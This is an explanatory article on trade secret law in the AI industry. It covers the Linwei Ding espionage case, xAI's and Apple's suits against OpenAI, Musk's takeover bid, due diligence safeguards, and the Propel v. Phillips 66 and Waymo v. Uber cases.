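The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes some trade secret theft a federal crime, under two offenses called theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. The Act can apply even when both companies are American. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant meant to benefit somebody other than the owner. For economic espionage, they have to prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The maximum sentences are 10 years in prison per count for theft and 15 for espionage. Courts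 can also fine a company. The maximum fine for theft is $5 million or three times what the secret was worth to the company, whichever is greater. For espionage, it is $10 million or three times that value, whichever is greater.

Prosecutors can often bring other charges. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists computer fraud and wire fraud among them, and notes that trade secret offences can support a racketeering case.

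The main AI case under the act is against Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to trial evidence described in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he also had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China.

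Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions and acquitted him of those charges because the evidence did not show that, at the time of the uploads, he had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding had applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after the uploads. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported, but prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended or knew when he took the files. In June, the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself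 and his start-up, Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), which was enough for theft but not for espionage.

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which NDTV Profit reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500.

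American sentencing guidelines set a range of only zero to six months for the offence. The judge thought this too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, so the low range suggests that prosecutors had trouble estimating Google's loss. Companies that sue over stolen AI methods would have much the same trouble estimating damages.

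The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The US government has acted against companies linked to Ding without waiting for the appeals. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The department alleged that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The government can impose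 such sanctions without first persuading a jury, and they can freeze a company's American assets and restrict its banking.

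## When does hiring from a rival become theft of its secrets?

When a researcher leaves one AI developer for another and takes files, the old employer can sue the researcher, the new employer or both. The case against the researcher is usually easier to make, because the old employer's computer logs may record who copied what. The new employer has more money and the competing product, but it may never have seen the files. Two lawsuits against OpenAI show how much depends on what the hiring company itself did. xAI sued over the source code behind its chatbot, Grok, and a judge dismissed the case. Apple sued over unreleased hardware, and about three months later OpenAI promised in court not to use the disputed material.

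### xAI's suit against its engineer

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI offered a job to Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first engineers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegation that Li sold about $7 million of company stock and quit three days later. xAI also alleged that when it confronted him, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to conceal it. xAI sued him on 28 August. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, violation of a California law on computer access, and fraud. Li has denied wrongdoing.

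At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer accepted that Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco would issue a temporary restraining order. The lawyer worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

Lin issued the order the same day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. He also had to list every place he had kept those files and answer questions under oath within ten days. The judge let him object to these demands under the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and left that dispute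 for later.

The order also barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. For an AI engineer, that comes close to a ban on the new job. Judge Lin tied the ban to the files and not to what Li remembered, so in principle it would end once the files were gone. But xAI had to confirm that they were gone, which gave it some control over how soon Li could work again. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless Lin extended it, and it did not include a ruling on whether Li had stolen anything.

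OpenAI says Li never worked for it. xAI was still suing him in June 2026, according to *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026).

### Eight departures and a cloud link

On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to obtain its secrets, and had used large pay offers to induce Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal source code as they left. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) outlines the allegations, and OpenAI's motion to dismiss gives more detail. OpenAI wrote the motion to make the complaint look weak, but it quotes the allegations closely.

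In the most suspicious episode xAI alleged, an OpenAI recruiter contacted Li on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, about a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage location, and Li uploaded xAI's source code to the cloud the next day. But he used his own account, and xAI never alleged that he had put anything in the location OpenAI sent him. OpenAI said the link led to hiring paperwork.

Fraiture joined OpenAI on 2 September. xAI alleged that after accepting the job he copied source code from his work laptop to a personal device on 31 July, kept it for at least a few weeks and misled xAI about it. xAI also said that he deleted the code while he was on paid leave from the company. It didn't allege that he had the code after he started at OpenAI, or that he had passed it on before then.

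A finance executive left xAI for a job at OpenAI that dealt with data centres. xAI said that he had called its data-centre operations its "secret sauce", and OpenAI replied that he had been talking about the team. When he left, he refused to sign a form and answered with profanity, which xAI took as a sign that he didn't care about its secrets. xAI did not allege that he had taken any files. It also named several other employees but alleged only that they had moved to OpenAI.

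### What xAI had to show

xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had induced the theft, received the code with reason to know that it was stolen, or used it. A company can also be liable for what its own employees do with a secret in their work. An American judge tests a complaint against these rules before the defendant has to hand over much evidence. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make wrongdoing plausible, which takes more than showing that it is possible. Facts that fit an innocent explanation just as well don't help much.

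Nearly everything xAI alleged about OpenAI had an innocent explanation. Recruiters contact candidates and send them links. xAI had itself offered Li and Fraiture millions of dollars, so it could hardly argue that high pay from OpenAI must have been a reward for bringing code. Eight people left xAI at about the same time, which might point to a raid by OpenAI or to trouble at xAI.

OpenAI discussed two earlier cases from the same federal court that show where the line between hiring and theft had been. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), the plaintiff alleged that an employee had repeatedly met a competitor's chief executive, conspired with him, downloaded thousands of secret files, erased the evidence and gone to work for the competitor. The competitor said that the files had not reached its systems but would not confirm that it had screened or investigated its new employee. The court still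 dismissed the claims against the competitor because nothing in the complaint suggested that the employee had used the files after he changed jobs.

Judge Lin reached the opposite result in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI* (2025). The plaintiff alleged that its former employee still had the stolen material and that the new company had used it to launch competing products remarkably quickly. One of these products had functions similar to those of the stolen code. So a plaintiff can get past this stage without a confession or an intercepted message if it can point to competitor behaviour that the theft would explain. xAI didn't identify any OpenAI product that had changed in a way xAI's code would explain.

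### The two dismissals

Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). Her ruling left the former employees exposed to legal claims. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) described xAI as having sued the wrong party, even if the alleged thefts were serious.

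xAI had three weeks to file a better complaint. It asked the judge to pause the case for six months so that it could investigate, a request OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused on 9 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), because xAI should have investigated before it sued.

That is hard on a company that really has lost its code, since the proof of what happened next is on its competitor's computers. But xAI was better placed than many plaintiffs. It had its own logs and a court order to examine Li's devices and accounts, where a transfer to OpenAI might well have left traces. His objections may have limited what xAI could see, but it sued OpenAI 22 days after the judge signed that order.

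xAI's new complaint, filed in March, focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI wanted secrets related to Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. It alleged that OpenAI knew its forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning, and that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training methods that Li understood. OpenAI had told the court in October that the presentation never took place. Lin did not have to decide whether it did, because she had to assume that xAI's factual allegations were true.

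Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without leave to amend, because she thought it would be "futile" to continue. xAI had described a motive for OpenAI and had shown that Li knew things OpenAI would want to know, but neither shows that OpenAI asked for secrets. Asking candidates to discuss their work is routine, Lin wrote, and a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that she saw nothing sinister in OpenAI trying to work out where Li would fit best. According to Stempel, she also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

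xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would appeal. Hours later OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, arguing that xAI had "sued OpenAI first and looked for evidence later", as Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, reported. OpenAI had to show that xAI had sued in bad faith, and the judge turned it down on 30 September. xAI's allegations had fallen short, she held, but they were not "objectively specious", in the words of Konnath (2026). That roughly means claims that look respectable and have no evidence behind them.

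A million dollars is trivial to either company. The ruling matters more to a small start-up that hires one engineer from a large developer, because the start-up could win twice, as OpenAI did, and still have to pay its own lawyers.

### Apple's suit over hardware

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 in a case about consumer devices, not AI models. OpenAI had paid nearly $6.5 billion for io Products, a hardware start-up co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, and more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. The two companies are also partners, since Apple has built ChatGPT into its software.

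Apple also sued io Products and two former employees who had moved to OpenAI. One is now OpenAI's hardware chief. The other is Chang Liu, an engineer who Apple says kept a company laptop and exploited a weakness in its network to download confidential files (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Counterclaims Against Apple In Hardware Secrets Case* (2026)). Blumberg reported that Apple also accused OpenAI of encouraging Apple employees to share information, components and drawings for upcoming products. The information allegedly covered product design, testing, manufacturing and suppliers.

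OpenAI denies all of this. It says Apple wants to stop people from leaving and is presenting "ordinary job interviews" as theft. It also says Apple built its case on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he resigned.

Apple asked for an injunction while the case continued. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI then agreed not to use the material Apple says its former employees stole, and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices that may contain it. The judge can enforce the agreement. He resisted a broader request to inspect every device and repository that held Apple's secrets, calling it a "huge ask", and Apple's lawyer answered that the company would limit itself to a small number of people.

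OpenAI's promise not to use Apple's secrets was not an admission that it had used them. OpenAI says it has no use for them. If so, it gives up little by making the promise, and it avoids the risk of losing in open court shortly before it sells shares to the public. If its engineers had been relying on Apple's drawings, it would give up much more. Outsiders can't tell which is true.

Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and later returned had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. OpenAI said the files included images, engineering data and supplier information, and that the employee had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for these claims and that OpenAI was trying to distract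 from the case against it.

On 27 November OpenAI countersued. It claims Apple encourages staff to keep work files on personal iCloud and iMessage accounts, then makes anyone leaving for a competitor go the same day, before they can separate the company's files from their own. OpenAI calls the results "trapdoors" that let Apple accuse former employees of theft, according to WSVN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight*. OpenAI also accuses Apple of pressing suppliers not to work with it. Apple says it trains staff to keep work and personal files apart and doesn't pursue people who keep files by accident. It also says the court has "already" ordered OpenAI to stop using its information, wording that suggests OpenAI lost a ruling when it had made a voluntary promise.

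### Why the cases went differently

| | *xAI v. OpenAI* | *Apple v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged secrets | Source code and training know-how | Drawings, components, manufacturing and supplier information |
| What OpenAI allegedly did | Sent messages through a recruiter, offered high pay, asked about past work | Encouraged Apple staff to share materials, with its hardware chief involved |
| Accused of copying files | Li, who never joined, and Fraiture, who deleted the code before he started | Liu, who joined OpenAI |
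| Question for the judge | Does the complaint describe a plausible case? | Should OpenAI be under a ban until the case is decided? |
| Outcome by late November 2026 | Dismissed without leave to amend; xAI has given notice of appeal | Enforceable promise, with no finding that OpenAI took anything |

Apple's main advantage over xAI is its allegation that OpenAI asked recruits to bring confidential material. If a company's hardware chief encourages recruits to bring drawings from their old employer, the company can't easily claim that a rogue recruit acted alone. xAI could only ask the judge to infer such a request from the timing of a recruiter's messages and OpenAI's need to catch up.

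Apple also sued people who work at OpenAI, where they could use what they allegedly took. By xAI's own account, neither of its two engineers was in that position.

In 2023, in Apple's case against the chip start-up Rivos, Judge Davila held that an engineer's mere possession of Apple's information did not suggest that he had used it in his new job. OpenAI relied on that ruling in its dispute with xAI. Davila's readiness to side with Apple and restrain OpenAI in 2026 suggests that he saw more than possession in that case.

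Still, the two judges were answering different questions. Lin was considering whether xAI had described a case at all, while Davila was considering whether to restrict OpenAI until the court decides the case. That kind of temporary order depends partly on how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The "highly likely" remark was about the temporary order, and OpenAI could still win at trial.

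A trade secret case is probably easier to bring when it involves hardware. Someone either has a drawing or component or doesn't, and a supplier can say who called. The most valuable thing a researcher can bring from another AI developer may be a fact short enough to state in a sentence, such as which reward design failed and at what scale. A developer whose methods leaked that way would have a case more like xAI's than Apple's, even if the leak really happened.

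### Where an interview turns into inducement

Under Lin's ruling, an interviewer is safe asking a candidate to describe the hardest problem they have solved, but not asking them to bring the training code, even if the candidate never brings it. Many questions fall between these two. For example, an interviewer who knows that a candidate works on a competitor's unreleased model might ask which learning rates made the training unstable. The question concerns past work, but an honest answer would reveal something the competitor has good reason to keep secret. Lin did not have to rule on such a question because xAI could not say what anyone had asked Li or what he had answered.

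In a job interview, how specific the questions are probably matters most. An interviewer can judge how a candidate thinks from a general question, even if the answer leaves out every number, so a question that only the competitor's exact settings can answer has little use in choosing whom to hire. Other facts could also count against the company, such as a bonus that depends on delivering a file, or a request to move the conversation to an app that deletes messages. Contact over Signal alone wasn't enough in xAI's case.

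The hiring company's knowledge also matters. In its first motion, OpenAI complained that xAI had not identified who saw Li's presentation or whether they had the expertise to recognise confidential material. A recruiter might not recognise it, but a senior researcher in the same field would often see at once that a slide showed a competitor's unpublished results. A company whose researchers sat through such a talk and took notes would have trouble claiming that it had no reason to know the material was confidential.

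An employer can lower the risk by telling candidates in writing not to reveal confidential information, stopping any interview that strays into it, and making new staff confirm that they have brought no files from their old employer. Apple cites such policies in its defence against OpenAI's accusation. They are evidence of good faith, but they are easy to write and a company can ignore them in practice, so a court should give more weight to what interviewers did.

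### Who should bear the risk

In its answer to xAI, OpenAI argued that employees "have every right to go where they choose" and that xAI was suing to frighten current and former staff out of leaving. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but xAI's complaint gives the argument some support. It named people in a public lawsuit over alleged theft when its only claim about them was that they had changed jobs. That could hurt someone's reputation for years, and colleagues who were thinking of leaving would notice.

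A stricter rule would also change how companies hire. If asking candidates about past work could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious developer would ask fewer questions or avoid hiring from its closest competitors. The researchers with the most relevant experience would then be the hardest to hire, and knowledge would spread more slowly, including general skills that nobody owns.

The argument for making employers more liable is that the new employer benefits from whatever a recruit brings, while the recruit bears most of the legal risk. Li faced a lawsuit, a criminal investigation and a ban on working in his field, while OpenAI got the case against it dismissed. That may well be fair, since no court has found that OpenAI received anything from him, but the incentive would be the same if it had. Li allegedly made about $7 million from his shares. The earlier example valued a lead at $500 million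 a month, so $7 million is worth about ten hours of it. Suing one engineer can't recover the value of such a lead, or do much to discourage the company that gains it.

*Alert Enterprise* shows the weak point in the current rule, which is that a company does better legally if it avoids finding out whether an employee took a rival's files. The competitor in that case would not confirm that it had even investigated an employee accused of taking thousands of files, and it still got out of the case. The law limits this by also covering what a company should have known, but the plaintiff first has to find facts that show it.

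OpenAI argued against xAI that access to secrets is not misuse, and it now complains against Apple about a returning employee who took files. The two positions are consistent because OpenAI alleges copying and a presentation to senior executives, not just a change of job. If OpenAI can prove the presentation, its claim that Apple itself received secrets will be stronger than anything xAI pleaded.

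Lin's rule seems right for interviews. Companies need to ask candidates about their past work, and treating every such question as suspicious would mostly hurt researchers who had taken nothing. But the rule seems too lenient once a former employer can show that a recruit copied its code before joining a competitor. A court could then reasonably require the new employer to explain what it did to keep the code out, without presuming guilt. This would give companies a reason to check recruits' devices before anybody sued, and engineers who left with only their experience would be no worse off.

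## Can a takeover bid or investment talks be used to look inside a rival?

A company that wants to buy or invest in a competitor can ask for far more information than a recruit from that competitor could bring, because buyers normally inspect a business before they commit money. This inspection, called due diligence, can include accounts, contracts, source code and interviews with staff. If the deal collapses, the would-be buyer's people still know what they learned.

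The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what a secret is worth until it has seen the secret, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Suppose a training method would save a developer two months, worth $1 billion on the figures used earlier. The owner knows that the method works, but a buyer that has seen nothing might give it even odds and offer $500 million at most. An owner who wants $800 million has to prove that the method works, and may reveal it in the process.

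A confidentiality agreement makes it risky for a buyer to use the method without paying. But if being caught would cost the buyer $4 billion, paying $800 million for the method is cheaper only when the chance of being caught is above 20%.

The problem is more serious for AI companies than for most. Someone who inspects a factory and then drops the deal can't take the machines, but an AI company's value lies mostly in weights, data and methods, which people can copy or remember. Weights are the easiest of these to show safely, since the seller can keep them on its own servers and let the buyer query the model. The seller can also show samples of its data. But it may be unable to reveal only part of a method. If a buyer wants to know why a model was so cheap to train, the explanation may give away the whole method.

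### Musk's offer for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025, a group led by Musk that included xAI and several investment firms offered to buy the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. They set out their terms in a letter of intent, which usually comes before a full contract. OpenAI's lawyers soon filed the letter in court as part of Musk's existing lawsuit against the company.

Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* that the group offered $97.375 billion in cash. In return for considering the purchase, it wanted "access to any assets, facilities, equipment, books, and records" connected with the business, and to "particular personnel". It planned to review OpenAI's financial projections in detail, especially what drove its revenue growth. OpenAI had until 10 May to agree to a sale or decline in writing.

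Musk said the aim of the bid was to return OpenAI to being an "open-source, safety-focused force for good", according to SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought Musk wanted to "slow down a competitor and catch up with his thing". The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, called the offer an attempt by Musk "to disrupt his competition", according to Bloomberg (2025).

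The access clause is weak evidence of a plan to spy, because buyers' letters routinely contain one and no buyer would pay nearly $100 billion for a company without inspecting it. If OpenAI had been willing to sell, its lawyers would have negotiated limits on access before sharing any files.

Still, a clause that is harmless in a pension fund's letter can put confidential information at risk when one of the bidders trains competing models. Read literally, "any" records would include training code, test results and notes on failed runs. xAI might also have wanted to hire the staff who could best explain those records.

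The bidders had no way to enforce the request. An American board can generally refuse to open its books to an unwelcome bidder, and OpenAI's board rejected this bid after four days. A publicly traded British company would have less freedom. If it gives information to one bidder, Britain's Takeover Code requires it to give the same information, on request, to any other genuine bidder, even one it likes less. A competitor could therefore get information the company had shared with an earlier bidder by making a genuine bid of its own.

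### The "sham bid" claim

When OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI in April 2025, it called the offer a "sham bid" and part of a campaign of harassment (OpenAI, 2025). It alleged that the letter included no evidence of financing and that the price was a joke based on a character in a science fiction novel. It also said that responding had taken money and time, because the board had to commission legal and financial analyses and get briefings from senior staff.

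The allegation most relevant to secrets concerns Ron Baron, an investor who backed the bid. According to OpenAI, Baron suggested on CNBC that the bid's purpose, as someone had pitched it to him, was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI also says that Baron had committed only $5 million, about 0.005% of the price, and had hardly followed the project. If so, his remark is weaker evidence of Musk's purpose than the same statement from Musk would be.

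OpenAI also alleged an earlier attempt. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 without announcing it. A few weeks later, OpenAI says, his personal lawyer demanded confidential company documents, citing Musk's past role as a donor and director. When OpenAI asked for the usual restrictions on their use, the lawyer allegedly replied that OpenAI would "regret this conversation". OpenAI says Musk got access to the information he wanted. If that account is right, his old ties to the company gave him more access than the $97 billion offer did, since OpenAI also says none of the investors had inspected the business.

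Musk asked the court to dismiss OpenAI's claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 12 August 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Her ruling allowed the claims to continue but did not establish that they were true. In March, she had refused to block OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business, writing that Musk's takeover bid undermined his "claim of irreparable harm" (Fortune, 2025).

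The trial in spring 2026 did not settle whether the bid was a sham. It dealt with two of Musk's own claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust (Fortune, 2026). Taylor testified that the offer surprised him because a group of for-profit investors wanted to buy the nonprofit, which seemed to contradict the spirit of Musk's lawsuit, DW reported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed both claims (Fortune, 2026). In July she appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims and any other claims or counterclaims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). The mediation would cover OpenAI's sham-bid claim if the company still wants to pursue it.

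Musk may have had reasons for the bid that had nothing to do with secrets. The bid put a public price on the nonprofit's assets just as OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would require valuing them. It could therefore have hurt OpenAI even if nobody at xAI expected to see confidential information.

### How sellers protect themselves

A willing seller has several safeguards, and normally starts with a confidentiality agreement that lets the buyer use the information only to assess the deal. Courts enforce these agreements. In 2012 a Delaware court barred the building materials company Martin Marietta for four months from pursuing a hostile bid for its competitor Vulcan, because it had used information from earlier friendly talks. But buyers often insist on a sentence acknowledging that they may already be working on something similar, which gives them a ready defence against a claim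 of misuse.

The seller usually asks for a ban on poaching too, often for a year or two. These bans commonly exempt people who answer a public job advertisement, and a researcher who has met the buyer's team knows whom to contact about a job. The ban also can't legally go much further than the deal requires. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and four other companies for agreeing not to approach each other's employees.

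The seller puts documents in a data room, an online archive that records who opened which file. A careful seller adds them in stages, starting with general finances and holding back the most sensitive technical files until the price is nearly settled. This limits what a buyer can learn from a few weeks of insincere talks, but a buyer can still back out on the last day, after seeing those files. A seller short of money may also have to share them early to keep the buyer interested.

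The two sides can agree to restrict the most sensitive files to a clean team, a small group that passes on only approved summaries. It usually consists of outside advisers, sometimes with employees who have no role in the competing business. This is probably the best protection, since the people who could use the secret never see it. But few people can judge whether an unpublished AI technique is any good, and most of them work for a competitor or may soon. Even a careful summary can reveal too much, for instance that an unusual approach cut training costs by a third.

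The seller can also let experts read source code on an isolated computer in a supervised room, without phones or copying. This prevents them from taking a copy of the code, but it does little to protect a reward design that a specialist can remember.

If the talks fail, the buyer has to return or destroy the files. Agreements often exempt automatic backups and copies that lawyers keep for their records. The buyer's own work is harder to deal with, because its analysts will have put the seller's figures into spreadsheets and forecasts, and deleting the seller's name from these doesn't remove the seller's information.

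A seller can make a failed deal expensive for the buyer by negotiating a termination fee, though small sellers can rarely get one. Adobe paid Figma, a design software company, $1 billion when it abandoned its purchase of the company in December 2023 because of opposition from competition authorities. Such a fee partly solves Arrow's problem, because the buyer pays something even if it only looks at the seller's information and doesn't buy.

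### What people remember

Some confidentiality agreements contain a residuals clause, which lets the receiving company use whatever its people remember unaided. It normally excludes anything they memorised on purpose, and gives no licence to patents or copyrights. Large technology companies like such clauses because their engineers meet many smaller companies and can't keep track of where every idea came from.

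That concern is fair, because without a residuals clause a company might have to keep its best engineers out of every negotiation or face a lawsuit whenever it later built something similar. But the clause generally leaves short secrets less protected than long ones. Nobody can remember a file of weights, but an engineer can easily remember that a certain data mixture ruined a training run. A developer that signs a residuals clause and then explains its methods in a meeting has probably given away the part of its know-how that is hardest to trace. The exception for deliberate memorisation hardly helps, because the owner would have to prove that a listener intended to memorise the information.

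The owner can refuse the clause, limit it to general ideas, or keep technical staff out of meetings with anyone who insists on it. A start-up that needs the deal more than the buyer does may not be able to do any of this.

### Antitrust limits before closing

Competition law restricts these exchanges even when the owner of the information is willing to share it. Two companies that want to merge remain competitors until the deal closes, and it may never close. If they exchange future prices, customer terms or capacity plans before then, they may compete less hard or start to coordinate. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an information exchange can be part of such an agreement. Large deals also have a waiting period during which the buyer must not take control of the target.

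In January 2025 three American oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, then a US record, for breaking the waiting-period rules. In the earlier example, a developer's lead is worth that much every eight hours. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million, partly because it had received sensitive information from a Portuguese company before its purchase of that company was approved. Courts later reduced the fine slightly.

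These rules allow due diligence as long as the parties share only what they need and keep sensitive details away from people who set prices or plan products. They exist to protect customers rather than the owner of a secret, so they protect launch dates and prices better than training methods. A long antitrust review can increase the risk of a leak. Two leading developers that agreed to merge might wait a year or more for a decision while their staff planned the combination, and then have to compete again if the authorities blocked it.

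### A fuel company that went it alone

The clearest example of a bidder competing with its target after due diligence comes from the fuel business. Propel Fuels, a small Californian company, sold renewable diesel and an ethanol-based fuel. Phillips 66, one of the largest American oil companies, signed a confidentiality agreement with Propel in September 2017 and later offered to buy it for $40 million, plus up to $25 million for Propel's managers if they met certain targets. Propel agreed not to negotiate with anyone else.

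Phillips staff opened Propel's data room more than 6,300 times and downloaded 2,768 records, according to the Superior Court of California, County of Alameda's *Order re Exemplary Damages; Interest; and Case Management Issues* (2025). During this period, one Phillips adviser wrote that the company was "buying a ten-year head start in renewables". Nick Dombalis, the executive supervising the purchase, then came to oppose it, but Propel kept hearing that all was well.

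| 2018 | Inside Phillips 66 | What Propel heard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Dombalis argued against buying Propel and noted how much Phillips had learned in four months | The deal was on track |
| 27 June | Neither Dombalis nor his supervisor had approved the purchase | Only the chairman's approval was missing |
| 24 August, a Friday | Staff began removing the word "Propel" from a list of possible fuel sites | Phillips was ending the talks |
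| 27 August, a Monday | The same team wrote to California regulators about entering the market | Nothing |
| 13 September | Dombalis received a financial model that still contained Propel's data | Nothing |

Phillips knew about clean teams but chose not to use one. It said bringing in new people would have been expensive, so almost the same group that had inspected Propel built the competing business.

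In October 2024 a jury found that Phillips had wilfully and maliciously misappropriated dozens of trade secrets, and awarded Propel $604.9 million for what Phillips had gained. Phillips said it would consider its legal options, according to Claims Journal's *Phillips 66 Hit With $604.9M US Verdict in Fuel Trade-Secrets Case* (2024). In July 2025 Judge Michael Markman added $195 million in punitive damages, three times the full value of the failed deal. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) calls this one of the largest such awards in recent years. Markman also suspended enforcement of the judgment, so Propel couldn't collect the money immediately.

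The confidentiality agreement had ruled out punitive damages. Markman held that this didn't protect Phillips, because California law doesn't let a company limit its liability for wilful injury in advance. He added that if keeping Propel's information separate was too difficult or expensive, Phillips should probably have bought the company. The total award is about 12 times what the purchase would have cost.

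Propel won with evidence that an AI developer might not have. Phillips had left emails, download records and spreadsheets containing another company's numbers. Engineers who came away knowing only which of ten training methods worked would have no such spreadsheet to clean up. The case also suggests that the victim is more likely to be a small AI start-up with one good idea and little cash, as Propel's position was similar, than a company like OpenAI, which can reject a bid within a week. A frontier developer that inspects such a start-up may conclude, as Phillips did, that it can manage alone.

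### When the target brings the secrets

Due diligence can also uncover secrets that belong to someone else. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company called Otto. Uber bought Otto later that year for a reported $680 million. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, alleging that Levandowski had taken about 14,000 confidential files before he left.

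To protect itself, Uber had hired a forensics firm to examine the devices of Levandowski and others before it completed the purchase. The firm found that he had kept Google material, and Uber went ahead anyway. Uber later tried to keep the report confidential, but the courts ordered it to give Waymo a copy, and the report became evidence of what Uber knew.

The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's confidential information. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use the information, while denying that it had done so. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file and received an 18-month prison sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

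Uber's trouble came from what it did after reading the report, so the case is a poor reason for buyers to avoid looking. Uber could have cancelled the purchase, or kept Levandowski away from the technology in question until someone had dealt with the files. Developers that buy start-ups founded by a competitor's former researchers face the same choice.

### Investors with stakes in several developers

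An investor can learn a company's secrets without trying to buy it. Large shareholders in a private company often have a contractual right to see budgets and financial results, and board members also see product plans and strategy. For this reason, venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, traditionally avoided backing direct competitors.

That custom has weakened as AI developers have needed more money. According to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026), Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, both investors in OpenAI, were expected to join an Anthropic funding round of more than $20 billion. Sequoia also has a stake in xAI.

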